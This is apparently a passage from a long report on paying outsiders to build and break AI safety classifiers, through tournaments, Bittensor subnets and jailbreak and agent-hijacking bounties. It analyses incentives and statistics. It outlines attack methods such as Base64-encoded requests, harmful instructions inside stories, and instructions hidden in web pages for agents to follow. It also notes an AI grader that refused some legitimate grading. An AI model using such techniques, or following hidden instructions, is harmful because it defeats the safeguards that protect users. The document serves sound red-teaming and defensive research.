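The teams' ranks changed considerably between tournaments. Amazon's tables are anonymous, but the scores in *RedTWIZ* (2025), an article by an attacking team from Lisbon, place that team fourth of five in the first tournament and last in the third. The team then finished second in the final. Czech Technical University's team came first in the last round before the final, according to the university's *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* lists it as runner-up among the defenders, behind a team from the University of Illinois. A defender that seemed strong could also do much worse in the next round. *ASTRA* reports an attack success rate of 22% against one defender on security questions in the second tournament, and over 90% after the attackers had changed their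 system.

Sahai and colleagues believe the ranks changed because defenders trained on attacks from earlier tournaments. The more often an attacker won, the more examples of its methods defenders had to train their next version on. Defenders that lost more often also collected more examples to learn from. Attackers and defenders that did well in one tournament therefore tended to find the next one harder.

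Another cause was that the final included a panel of eight experts, who attacked the assistants by hand, tried them on legitimate tasks and assessed a sample of the attacks for novelty, so its ranking measured something different. Also, with only five opponents, a defender's rank can depend on one of them. In the third tournament, one attacker caused 89 of the leading defender's 146 losses and 131 of the runner-up's 171. Without that attacker, the runner-up would have led by about 93 points to 89. The results also list 119 of the third-placed defender's 250 losses as "failures", apparently technical ones. These counted as wins for the attackers and decided which attacker came third.

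Training on earlier attacks makes defenders safer, but it also gives attackers a reason to hold back their best techniques. All the prize money depended on the final, and the earlier tournaments mattered mainly for qualifying. Suppose a new technique wins 40% of conversations the first time an attacker uses it, but defenders then learn to stop it and the attacker falls back on older methods that win 15%. Using the technique in the first tournament would lower the attacker's success rate in the final from 40% to 15%. Defenders have a similar reason to hide a new safeguard, since attackers who encounter it early have more time to find a way around it.

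If the prizes depended on the average of all four events, the attacker would get (40 + 15 + 15 + 15)/4 = 21.25% whichever event it used the technique in. Waiting would gain nothing, and another team might use the technique first. Sahai and colleagues therefore propose holding tournaments more often, or keeping all systems online in a continuous competition, and ranking teams by a weighted average of several results. If later rounds count for more, attackers again have some reason to wait. The organisers do not say whether any team held a technique back. Doing so would hurt the sponsor, because defenders would first face the strongest attacks when they had no further round in which to repair their systems.

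### The 2026 edition

Amazon is running a second edition in 2026, again with ten selected teams and the same grants and prizes. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* quotes a participant who puts the number of applications to enter in the hundreds. The assistants now have to extend whole web applications, and attackers look for exploitable flaws in the finished product, so defenders gain less from satisfying a code analyser's checks.

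Amazon's new rules partly adopt the organisers' proposal on utility. Attacking teams also build simulated benign users that ask each assistant to complete programming tasks, and automated tests check whether the result works. Defending teams build simulated malicious users to use against one another's assistants. Utility now counts in the rankings of both sides. An attacking team therefore appears to gain when its benign user gets the task done, which gives it a reason to write clear requests but little reason to look for legitimate ones that an assistant would wrongly refuse. The rules also no longer fix the number of tournaments at three. Amazon scheduled the final for September 2026 and the winners' announcement for October, and no results had appeared by early October.

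### An open tournament

In *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe a tournament they ran for SaTML, an academic conference on machine-learning security. Anyone could enter for free, and each team received $20 of credit for using the language models. Defenders had to stop a model from revealing a six-character secret in its instructions. They could add their own instructions and two filters that changed or blocked the model's answers. Attackers then tried to extract the secret. There was only one round, so defenders could not fix the weaknesses that attackers found.

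Of the 163 teams that registered, 39 submitted a total of 72 defences. The organisers accepted 44 after checking that the models remained useful for unrelated requests. Attackers broke all 44 at least once.

This happened even though only 4% of the 137,063 attack conversations succeeded. Amazon's measure, the average share of conversations in which the defence holds, would give a success rate of 96%. But attacking teams averaged about 116 conversations with each defence they tried, and in 610 of the 1,186 pairings of a team with a defence, the team got the secret at least once. A real attacker can also keep trying and may need only one success. The SaTML organisers therefore ranked defences by how few teams had broken them. Amazon's defenders would have done badly on that measure too. In 74 of the 75 pairings over the three tournaments, the attacker got the defender to produce vulnerable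 code or help with a malicious request in at least one conversation.

The SaTML rules also directed attackers towards the strongest defences. Each time a team broke a defence, that defence's value fell by 15% for every team that broke it, so one broken by 14 teams, roughly the average number, was worth 10% of its original value. In Amazon's tournament, a win against the weakest defender counted as much as a win against the strongest, and the second-placed attacker in the third tournament earned 52% of its score from the weakest defender. SaTML attackers had less reason to hold techniques back, because the defences could no longer change and the first three teams to break each one received a bonus.

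The 44 broken defences do not show that selected and funded teams build better ones. The SaTML teams could not retrain the models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are both long outdated. Their task was also much narrower than classifying harmful content. All three winning defences planted false secrets to mislead attackers, which would not help a classifier. However, Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the defenders knew exactly which short string to protect and still failed, whereas a classifier has to recognise harm in forms that nobody can list in advance.

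Many participants correctly guessed that other teams would build defences like their own. The best attackers had a common approach that worked on many defences, and they adapted it for the harder ones. The variety of defences therefore grew more slowly than the number of defenders, while any extra attacker could break a defence that had held against everyone else. A sponsor who opens a tournament to the public probably gains more from the extra attackers than from the extra defenders.

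## Token networks that pay continuously

Bittensor already hosts continuous competitions of the kind Amazon's organisers proposed. It is a computer network that rewards work on AI with its own cryptocurrency, TAO. Its software publicly records who owns which tokens and issues new ones every 12 seconds under published rules.

Bittensor is divided into subnets, each of which pays for one kind of work, such as detecting deepfakes. A subnet's owner defines the task and the scoring rule. Entrants, called miners, do the work, and validators test it and publish scores. Validators need a stake, meaning tokens they have locked up themselves or tokens other holders have assigned to them in return for a share of the validator's earnings. The larger a validator's stake, the more its scores count.

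### How new tokens become pay

Since February 2025, each subnet has also had its own token, which participants can exchange for TAO at a market price. According to the *Emissions* page of Bittensor's documentation, a young subnet issues up to 7,200 of these tokens a day to its participants. By default, 18% go to the owner, 41% to the miners, and 41% to the validators and the people who lent them stake. This split was fixed when Lui and Sun (2025) described it in *Bittensor Protocol*, but owners can now change it, provided that miners get at least 33% and validators at most 50%.

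Nobody has to deposit prize money. The tokens are worth something only because people buy them, so in effect the buyers finance the work.

Each Bittensor validator scores the miners by dividing 100% among them, and the software combines these scores about every 72 minutes. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with about half of the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to that level. It then adds up the scores, weighted by stake, and pays miners in proportion to their totals.

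| | Stake | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator 1 | 40 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Validator 2 | 35 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Validator 3 | 25 | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Highest score with enough support | | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of miners' pay | | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |

Validator 1 may have given miner 1 such a high score because the same person runs both. The other validators do not support that score, so the software cuts it from 60% to 20%. Without the cut, miner 1 would have received 33.5% of the pay.

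This protection fails once one validator holds more than half of the stake. Suppose validator 1 has 51% and the others have 29% and 20%. Validator 1's scores now have enough support on their own, so they cap the other validators' scores. Miner 1's share of the pay rises to 50%, and miner 3's falls to 13% even though both other validators rated miner 3 above miner 1.

### Concentrated stake and copied scores

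Lui and Sun of FLock.io, which also develops decentralised AI, analysed 6.7 million daily records from 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets (accounts that hold tokens) had 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets together held a majority of the stake. These percentages include many miners, who don't need much stake, but even among validators the richest 1% held a median of 66%.

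Lui and Sun also conclude that the network rewards stake much more than quality. Miners' rewards had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.8 with their stake, but only about 0.1 to 0.3 with their performance. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula for miners' pay does not include their own stake, so the first correlation may arise because successful miners keep their earnings as stake. Performance was also measured by how far validators agreed about a miner, not by how accurate the miner's work was. The data end just before subnets got their own tokens, so stake may now be more or less concentrated.

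Lui and Sun propose capping stake at the 88th percentile. They calculate that this would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A large holder could probably get around the cap by splitting the stake among several wallets.

The pay rule for validators also gives them a reason to copy one another. Validators earn more when their scores are close to the consensus, as Bittensor's *Understanding Incentive Mechanisms* explains. The rule assumes that validators who test properly will agree, but a validator can also match the majority by copying its published scores, which saves the cost of testing. If nine of ten validators copy the tenth, the subnet has only one measurement of each miner, and nobody will notice a mistake in it.

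To discourage validators from copying each other's scores, Bittensor pays more to those who recognise a good miner early. This helps only when the ranking changes often. If the same deepfake detector leads for a month, a validator who copies the previous scores is wrong for only an hour or two of that month.

### Subnets that pay for classifiers

An early subnet, LLM Defender, paid miners for classifying prompts rather than for building models. The miners ran detectors on their own machines and returned a confidence score for whether a prompt was an attack on a language model, according to synapsec-ai's *LLM Defender Subnet (SN14)* (2023). The subnet combined the scores from hundreds of machines. Developers who used it got protection without training a classifier, but had to send their prompts to strangers' computers.

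Another subnet, It's AI, pays miners to tell human writing from machine writing. Its human examples came from the Pile, a large public collection of text. A miner could download the collection, store a short fingerprint of each text, and label every match as human without analysing the writing. According to the subnet's documentation, reproduced in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, validators counter this by taking a random run of sentences and adding one or two misspellings or removing an adjective, so the fingerprint no longer matches. This stops only the simplest form of the trick, because most sentences stay the same and a miner could fingerprint each one separately.

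It's AI also rewards detectors for avoiding false positives, but it divides the number of false positives by the number of all texts in the test, not just the human ones. If half of the texts are human, a detector that mislabels one in ten human texts as AI still gets 0.95 on this part of the score.

BitMind, a company that runs a subnet for detecting synthetic images, video and audio, had to rebuild its competition. The company explains in *GAS* that miners used to keep their detectors online around the clock. Coordinated attacks overloaded servers, and miners raced to register repeatedly to occupy most of the limited places. BitMind also wanted to pay miners to make fakes. A miner who made fakes and ran a detector could then have identified those fakes by looking them up in a saved list.

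Miners now submit the detector itself, and the subnet tests it in isolation so that it cannot consult an outside list. This also lets BitMind exclude copies of existing models and makes entry cheaper, because miners who build detectors no longer have to rent a server all day. *SN1, Apex*, by Macrocosmos, which operates another subnet, warns that miners are more likely to exploit a complex scoring method. However, BitMind's main problems came from how miners delivered their answers, and a simpler scoring method would not have solved them.

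### What BitMind's subnet rewards

Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe the current scoring rule. Both work at BitMind. A detector's score is

(M^1.2 × B^1.8)^(1/3).

M comes from the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the detector's yes/no predictions match the true labels. B comes from the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, reversed so that higher is better. A 1% increase in B raises the total by 0.6%, while a 1% increase in M raises it by 0.4%. Miners therefore have a strong reason to avoid confident mistakes, which badly hurt scores in the Deepfake Detection Challenge.

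The best detector for each medium takes the whole reward. A newcomer can replace it only by exceeding a threshold that starts high and falls over about a week. With the typical values BitMind gives, a detector that raises the record from 0.85 to 0.87 sets the threshold at 0.92, which then falls to 0.88. A rival that scores 0.90 would have to wait three and a half days to take the lead, and one that scores 0.875 would earn nothing. Setting the threshold above the record stops miners from winning with a slightly altered copy or a lucky score, but it also leaves small, real improvements unrewarded. A detector that is mediocre overall but excellent on one kind of fake also earns nothing, although BitMind might find it useful in a combined system.

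Miners who make fakes earn a basic reward for valid images or videos, and more if these fool the current detectors. Validators collect new fakes about every four hours, and the detectors' test data change weekly, according to BitMind's code repository. The test also includes public benchmarks, which miners can memorise, and a private set hidden from them.

The subnet's tests visibly affect what miners build. In BitMind's early benchmark of the subnet, accuracy on synthetic images was just over 83% for collections the company had held back, but above 94% for images from two techniques that validators used in their tests.

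Miyachi and Uys tested whether new data keeps detectors up to date. They ran older and newer versions of BitMind's product on fakes from generators that had not contributed to the oldest version's training data. AUC rose from 0.842 with the oldest version to 0.902 with the newest on images, and from 0.864 to 0.936 on video. This is good evidence that regular retraining on new fakes helps. It does not show whether paying miners is better than having staff collect the same fakes, because BitMind's employees also retrain and extend the winning models before the company uses them.

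On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a set of deepfakes that circulated on social media, the product's AUC for video was 0.822, compared with a published 0.79 for the best commercial detector. But at a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 24% of the fake videos. If one video in a thousand were fake, about 2% of the videos it flagged would be fake. The subnet's formula does not measure recall at a low false positive rate, so miners have no particular reason to improve it.

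### Trishool and the Halo guard model

Astroware's subnet, Trishool, pays miners to find prompts that get past a guard model. Validators confirm and score the prompts, and Astroware adds the successful ones, with variations, to its training data. Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha* describes the first guard model produced this way. The company started with Qwen3Guard-4B, a freely available guard model, and trained it further on its own synthetic data and on attacks from the subnet.

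Astroware reports that average F1 on seven public benchmarks rose from 0.8576 to 0.8654.

| Benchmark | F1, before and after | Recall, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.724, 0.767 | 57.0%, 62.5% | 1.05%, 1.05% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.824, 0.826 | 75.2%, 75.4% | 8.51%, 8.40% |
| HarmBench | 0.992, 0.992 | 98.5%, 98.5% | no harmless prompts |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.806, 0.817 | 80.5%, 85.3% | 8.64%, 10.54% |
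| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.974, 0.974 | 95.0%, 95.0% | no harmless prompts |
| ToxicChat | 0.819, 0.816 | 76.2%, 78.2% | 0.76%, 1.04% |
| WildGuardTest | 0.863, 0.865 | 79.4%, 80.6% | 3.72%, 4.57% |

Aegis accounts for 78% of the gain. The published rates imply that 582 of its 869 prompts are harmful and that Halo catches 364 of them, compared with 332 for the original model. Most of the improvement in the average therefore comes from 32 prompts. On the other six benchmarks, average F1 rose by only 0.002.

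On OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, recall and the false positive rate both went up, as they would if an operator lowered the original model's threshold. Astroware says it chose to accept more false positives to miss less harm. At the ToxicChat rates, a million messages, 100 of them harmful, would produce two more correct flags and about 2,800 more wrong ones. To find out whether Halo is the better classifier, Astroware would have to compare the two models' recall at the same false positive rate.

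We can also learn little from these results about what the miners contributed. Astroware says it has patched attacks such as harmful requests inside stories, requests in Base64 (a way of encoding text as letters and digits), and harmless openings followed by a harmful instruction. Public benchmarks may contain few such prompts, so Halo could have become much more resistant to these attacks with hardly any change in its F1. Its gain of 32 prompts could also have come entirely from Astroware's own synthetic data.

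A fair test would train one version of the classifier with the miners' attacks and one without, then run both on attacks that miners found later. It should also include harmless requests in the same disguises, as Amazon's utility tests eventually did. Encoding a prompt in Base64 takes one line of code, so Astroware's staff could have produced those examples without paying anyone. The stronger case for a subnet is that miners may find disguises the staff would not have thought of.

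### Pay that follows a token price

Miners earn tokens, so their pay depends on the token's market price. If the price halves, the miner with the leading deepfake detector earns half as much for the same accuracy. Buyers of the token may consider the quality of a subnet's work, but they also respond to sentiment in the cryptocurrency market, and few are likely to check a detector's false positive rate.

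The price also affects how much TAO the network puts into the pool where miners can sell their tokens. According to Bittensor's *Emission*, a subnet's share depended on the flow of TAO into and out of it from November 2025 to June 2026, and has depended on its average price since then. A newer rule in the documentation favours high-priced subnets even more. It multiplies a subnet's share s by

1/(1 + (θ/s)³),

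where θ is, by default, the share of the subnet in 32nd place. A subnet with twice that share keeps 89% of it, while one with half of it keeps 11%. If a subnet's price fell to a quarter and took it from the first position to the second, the network would put in about 32 times less TAO, before a final adjustment that makes all the shares add up to 100%. A sponsor that depends on miners could lose many of them for reasons unrelated to its classifier.

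Continuous payment still solves some problems that contests and tournaments have. Amazon selected ten university teams, but anyone who pays a registration fee can become a miner. BitMind's subnet does screen out weak detectors before the full test. A contest ends on a fixed date, and its winning classifier becomes outdated as new kinds of fake appear. On a subnet, those fakes become part of the test, and builders keep earning only if they adapt. Someone with a new way of deceiving detectors also loses a day's pay for every day they hold it back.

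A sponsor could get most of these benefits without a token by running the same weekly test and paying in dollars. Entrants would then know how many dollars a given score would earn, but the sponsor would have to fund the payments itself.

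## Bounties for failures that feed an in-house classifier

A sponsor can also build the classifier in-house, pay outsiders only to break it, and use the failures they find to improve the next version. Astroware's Trishool subnet pays for such attacks in tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI pay cash bounties, mostly for jailbreaks.

### From scope to retraining

The sponsor first chooses which failures to pay for. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) limits the company's ongoing programme to universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful questions, and to those that reveal detailed information about biological threats.

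To get access, participants apply through a form, sign a non-disclosure agreement and join through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for clients. Anthropic gives them the test questions and free use of a model with the same classifiers as its latest model. Without this arrangement, their attempts would look like misuse and they might lose their accounts.

Participants can submit a jailbreak at any time. Anthropic's staff grade how detailed and accurate the model's answers are and pay up to $35,000 on a sliding scale. The maximum was $15,000 in the first round, in 2024, and $25,000 in the second, which opened in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The second round was by invitation only, so that staff could respond quickly to each submission. It covered classifiers that Anthropic had not yet released, which gave the company a chance to fix weaknesses before anyone could exploit them.

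After paying a bounty, the sponsor still has to retrain the classifier. A classifier trained on the reported prompts alone may learn only their wording, so the staff also need many variations of the attack and harmless prompts of a similar form. Afterwards, they have to rerun old attacks to check that earlier fixes still work.

Mozilla's AI security team, 0DIN, turns findings from its own bounty programme into reusable tests for that last step. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the team has published a free scanner with six of these tests, while customers of a paid edition get nearly 500 that are not yet public. A public test also helps attackers, so it is most useful once developers have fixed the weakness it detects.

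Some failures require a new classifier design. After further attacks on its first classifiers, Anthropic replaced the separate input and output guards with an exchange classifier. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the change cut successful attacks by more than half but initially required 50% more compute.

### Anthropic's public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answered and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

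Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The same number of people passed the first question, so the count may leave out anyone who didn't. Four participants, one of them a team of two, passed all eight levels. One had a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline case, and two used methods that Anthropic did not consider universal. The company decided to pay all four a total of $55,000, or about $15 for each hour that all participants worked.

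Nobody passed every level until the last two of the seven days, when all four winners did. Anthropic would have reported that nobody had broken the system if it had stopped after five days. If each winner had been equally likely to succeed on any day, the chance of all four succeeding in the last two would have been (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Participants probably needed several days to learn how the classifiers behaved, and the cash offer may have drawn more effort.

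Anthropic had Claude grade the answers automatically by comparing each one with the answer of a model without safeguards and deciding whether the two shared enough detail. Claude refused to grade about 1% of all submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. That is a low error rate, but with only four winners, a single mistake at the last level could have cost someone thousands of dollars. Staff therefore regraded the work of two participants who had stopped one level short.

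The challenge was also easier than a real attack because participants learned from the grader at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. The four successes prove that the classifiers had weaknesses, but a criminal would have found them harder to exploit than the participants did.

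### What an unclaimed prize shows

In the 2024 round, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and nobody won the full prize. If every hour of work had the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, a rate of one per 1,000 hours would leave a 5% chance (e⁻³) of no successes in 3,000 hours. On that assumption, the result is good evidence that the rate was below one per 1,000 hours, but it can't rule out much lower rates. At one per 2,000 hours, twenty attackers working 200 hours each would still produce two universal jailbreaks on average.

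Even this calculation is possible only because Anthropic estimated the hours. Hours are also an imperfect measure of effort, since an expert gets more done in an hour than a beginner, and the public challenge suggests that people do better after days of practice.

A sponsor can also make its prize hard to win by using a classifier that blocks many harmless questions. The classifier in the 2024 round refused so many of them that Anthropic considered it impractical. The company greatly reduced those refusals before the public challenge, so the two results are for different systems. An unclaimed prize is informative only if the sponsor also publishes the false positive rate of the classifier that people attacked.

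Anthropic reports a more impressive figure for its later classifiers, 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand queries, based on testers finding one in 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours. This figure measures how often testers discovered a weakness, not how often an attack would work for someone who already knew about it.

In June 2026, Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 after internal tests and an external bounty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. By the same calculation as before, after 1,000 hours without a success, the true rate could still be as high as about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours.

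Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls that took the model off the market for two weeks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the model had identified several software flaws and written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic pointed out that less capable models could find the same flaws and that no universal jailbreak had been found. A government may still have reason to act on a bypass that is too narrow to win a prize.

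Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of the classifier's recall on others. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during everyday programming, which affects anyone who uses the model to write code.

### How scope directs the search

Most bounty hunters will not spend weeks looking for failures that pay nothing, so the list of eligible failures largely determines what they find. When OpenAI (2026) opened its public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it excluded jailbreaks. The programme mainly pays for ways to hijack AI agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways to evade account restrictions. It pays nothing for getting a model to use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine.

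An attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half of the time to qualify. This rule spares staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage. If 1,000 agents visit a web page with an attack that works one time in ten, it will hijack about 100 of them. The rule is also hard to apply with few trials. Suppose staff try each attack ten times and accept it if it works at least five times. They will reject 38% of attacks with a true success rate of 50%, and accept 15% of attacks with a true success rate of 30%.

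For jailbreaks, OpenAI runs private campaigns on harms it selects. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological risks into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. It may also pay smaller sums for partial successes. These payments give participants a reason to report a partial jailbreak instead of keeping it secret until it is complete, so the sponsor can learn about the weakness sooner.

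Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, has shifted its public contests from chatbots to agents. Its relaunched Arena opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants hide instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, and try to make the agent follow them. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the company's chief executive says that such attacks require much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. As a result, fewer people are both able and willing to take part. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan now offers exercises for beginners, in effect training future contestants.

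A sponsor that narrows its scope to the most serious failures also needs a way to rank them. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed scale, and has drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Quartz (2026) lists four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad that gain is, how easily an attacker could weaponize it and how easily others could discover it. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available, or greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task. If a sponsor based payments on this scale, a jailbreak could lose most of its value when a rival released a more capable model. Participants would then have a reason to report quickly, but would find it hard to predict what weeks of work might earn.

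### Paying for false positives

Few bounties reward people who find harmless items that a classifier wrongly flags. GPTZero, which sells a detector of AI-written text, offers $1,000 to the first person to find a passage of at least 750 words from 2020 or earlier that the detector's latest version rates as at least 75% AI. It also pays $100 for each shorter example of published human writing that gets such a rating.

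The company needs proof that a person wrote the text, and publication before modern chatbots existed is convincing evidence. But a bounty limited to old writing does not test the detector on how people write now, which may matter more to a student accused of cheating. Shorter passages need only a link to a publication, which allows newer texts but makes human authorship harder to verify. The rules also exclude machine translation, repeated phrases and other "trick passages", so that people can't win with text that nobody wrote for readers.

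GPTZero claims a false positive rate below 1 in 50,000 essay-length texts. If that is right, someone testing human essays at random would need to check more than 50,000 on average to find one error, and the $100 reward would come to less than 0.2 cents per essay. People seeking the reward would do better to look for kinds of writing that the detector handles badly. Their finds would help GPTZero improve the detector, but a small number of reward claims would not confirm the stated rate, because nobody knows how many texts people checked.

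A guard model's sponsor could run a similar bounty for harmless requests that the model blocks. Staff would have to judge each request against written rules, because a publication date cannot show whether it is harmless. False positives are also much easier to find than universal jailbreaks, so the sponsor would probably have to offer small rewards and pay only once for each kind of mistake. Otherwise, people would submit hundreds of versions of the same blocked question.

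### Duplicates and variants

Paying for each failing example rewards repetition. Someone who finds a style of writing that GPTZero misjudges could collect $100 for every passage in that style, unless the company stops accepting them. Anthropic avoids this by paying only for novel universal jailbreaks, but someone must then decide whether a reworded attack is new.

The sponsor could abuse that decision by rejecting a report as a duplicate and still using it for training. Under Anthropic's terms, the company judges submissions at its sole discretion, may use the data indefinitely and can forbid participants from disclosing even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. There are good reasons for these terms, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but they leave participants with little to rely on besides the company's reputation. Firedancer, which develops software for the Solana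 cryptocurrency network, accepts a stricter rule on the bounty platform Immunefi. It must prove that someone reported a flaw earlier, or treat the new report as valid and eligible for a reward.

AI has made duplicate reports much more common in software security. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Anthropic expects that other models will increasingly find the flaws one model has found, so from January 2027 it will give software developers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it discloses them, Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports. The same probably applies to jailbreaks,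 which gives sponsors less time to retrain their classifiers.

Duplicates can still be useful, because they help to estimate how many failures remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by counting how many animals they catch twice. If one group of participants finds 20 failures, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. The groups have found 25 different failures, so about five are left. The estimate assumes that the groups search independently. If both use the same AI model, they will find the same failures more often and the sponsor will underestimate how many remain.

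### The surge in AI-written reports

The best figures on overload come from bounties for software flaws, which are much older and larger than those for classifiers. HackerOne received a record number of reports in the third quarter of 2026, 130% more than in the same quarter of 2025 and 22% more than in the second quarter. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee (2026), HackerOne's vice president of operations, dates the surge to February, when more capable AI models came out, and adds that it has affected public programmes more than private ones. Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, gives similar figures for cryptocurrency bounty platforms. Immunefi received 136% more reports in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, and HackenProof received about 6,100 a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times as many as in December.

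An increase in reports does not necessarily lower their quality. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, used to confirm more than 15% of reports as real vulnerabilities. In 2025, the share fell below 5%, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026), and the project ended its bounty early the next year. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, reports in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the share has since recovered to about 15 or 16%, although nearly every report now involves AI and the volume has doubled again.

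In 2025, fewer than five of every 100 reports to the project described a real vulnerability. The project now gets about twice as many reports, and around 31 of every 200 are real. Removing the reward may have discouraged careless reporters, but many other open-source projects have seen the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement. The maintainers, who used to spend their time rejecting bad reports, now have far more real flaws to fix. If the same happens with bounties for classifiers, retraining could become the bottleneck.

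### Checks, caps and fees

Bounty platforms have responded partly by making anonymous mass submissions harder. HackerOne now verifies participants' identities before they can submit to a paid programme. This makes it harder for banned participants to return under new names, but it doesn't stop a verified participant from submitting many bad reports. It may also deter people with legitimate reasons for staying anonymous. GitHub requires a working demonstration of each flaw. For a jailbreak, a sponsor can run the submitted prompt on its own system, so most false claims should be easy to detect.

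AI can also do much of the sorting. HackenProof says AI handles 70% of its reports without human help. At the third quarter's volume, that leaves about 1,800 a month for staff, compared with about 2,500 reports of all kinds in December. HackerOne's AI agents process nearly half of all reports, mainly obvious spam and duplicates, and Lee says they match or beat human accuracy on these simpler cases. If a researcher comments on an automatically closed report, a person reviews it.

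Accuracy is a poor measure of such a system for the same reason it is a poor measure of a safety classifier. Kakavas reports in *Agents vs. agents* that the software company Elastic uses an AI agent that costs $2 per report and agrees with human decisions 85% of the time. If only 5% of reports were genuine, a program that rejected every report would be right 95% of the time. A sponsor needs to know what share of genuine reports the system rejects, which it can estimate by having people review a random sample of the rejections.

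Caps on the number of reports are easier to apply, but they don't depend on quality, so they can block valuable reports. Apple limits how many reports a researcher can submit and imposes a 30-day waiting period, though researchers can request a higher limit. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* describes an Italian startup, Bynario, that found a serious flaw in Apple's Mac software but could not report it because Apple had blocked its submissions. Bynario's own chief executive estimated the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000.

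Two cryptocurrency projects charge for each report. Since October 2026, Firedancer has required researchers to destroy one SOL, Solana's token, for every report they want considered for a reward, even if it turns out to be a duplicate. Ethereum also requires a payment that nobody receives. It offers no refunds and does not reply to reports it discards.

A fee of f discourages anyone whose chance of winning a reward R is below f/R. With a $50 fee and a $500 reward, the cutoff is 10%. A spammer with a 1% chance stays away because the expected reward is only $5, while an expert with a 40% chance expects $200 and pays the fee. An honest newcomer may have found a real failure but be unsure whether it is in scope or already reported. If the newcomer puts the chance of a reward at 8%, they won't submit the report, and the sponsor won't learn about the failure from them. Someone who can't afford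 to lose $50 may stay away even at much better odds.

With a $35,000 prize, the same fee deters only people who think their chance is below about 1 in 700. To deter everyone who thinks their chance is below 10%, the fee would have to be $3,500, which would exclude most students and hobbyists. A sponsor could instead take a small deposit and return it for any report that follows the rules and includes a reproducible failure, even if someone else reported it first. Honest newcomers would then risk much less, though the sponsor would still have to check every report.

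Private programmes avoid most of these problems by admitting only people whose earlier work the sponsor can check. Anthropic and OpenAI use them for biological risks, where secrecy is another reason to limit access. But people without a track record may have trouble getting in, and people with similar backgrounds may try similar attacks. A public challenge can help a sponsor find new people. The four winners in February 2025 only had to get past the classifiers, whatever their experience.

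## What goes unbuilt because nothing rewards it

Bounty hunters look for the failures that pay, and contest entrants work on whatever the test covers. A sponsor can pay the public to detect a harm only if four conditions hold. The sponsor must be able to share examples lawfully and safely. People must mostly agree on which examples are harmful. Answers must be cheap to check, because there will be thousands. And someone must care enough about the harm to fund the work.

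Deepfakes meet all four conditions. Organisers can hire actors and make the fakes themselves, so they can publish the videos and already know which ones are fake. Toxic comments in English come close, since the comments are public and raters are easy to find, although raters often disagree. Contests on these two subjects have drawn some of the largest numbers of entrants. Other harms fail at least one condition.

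### Examples that nobody can release

In most countries it is a crime to possess sexual images of children, so a sponsor can't publish a training set of them and an entrant can't collect one. A bounty for making an image generator produce such material doesn't help, because it would pay people to commit a crime.

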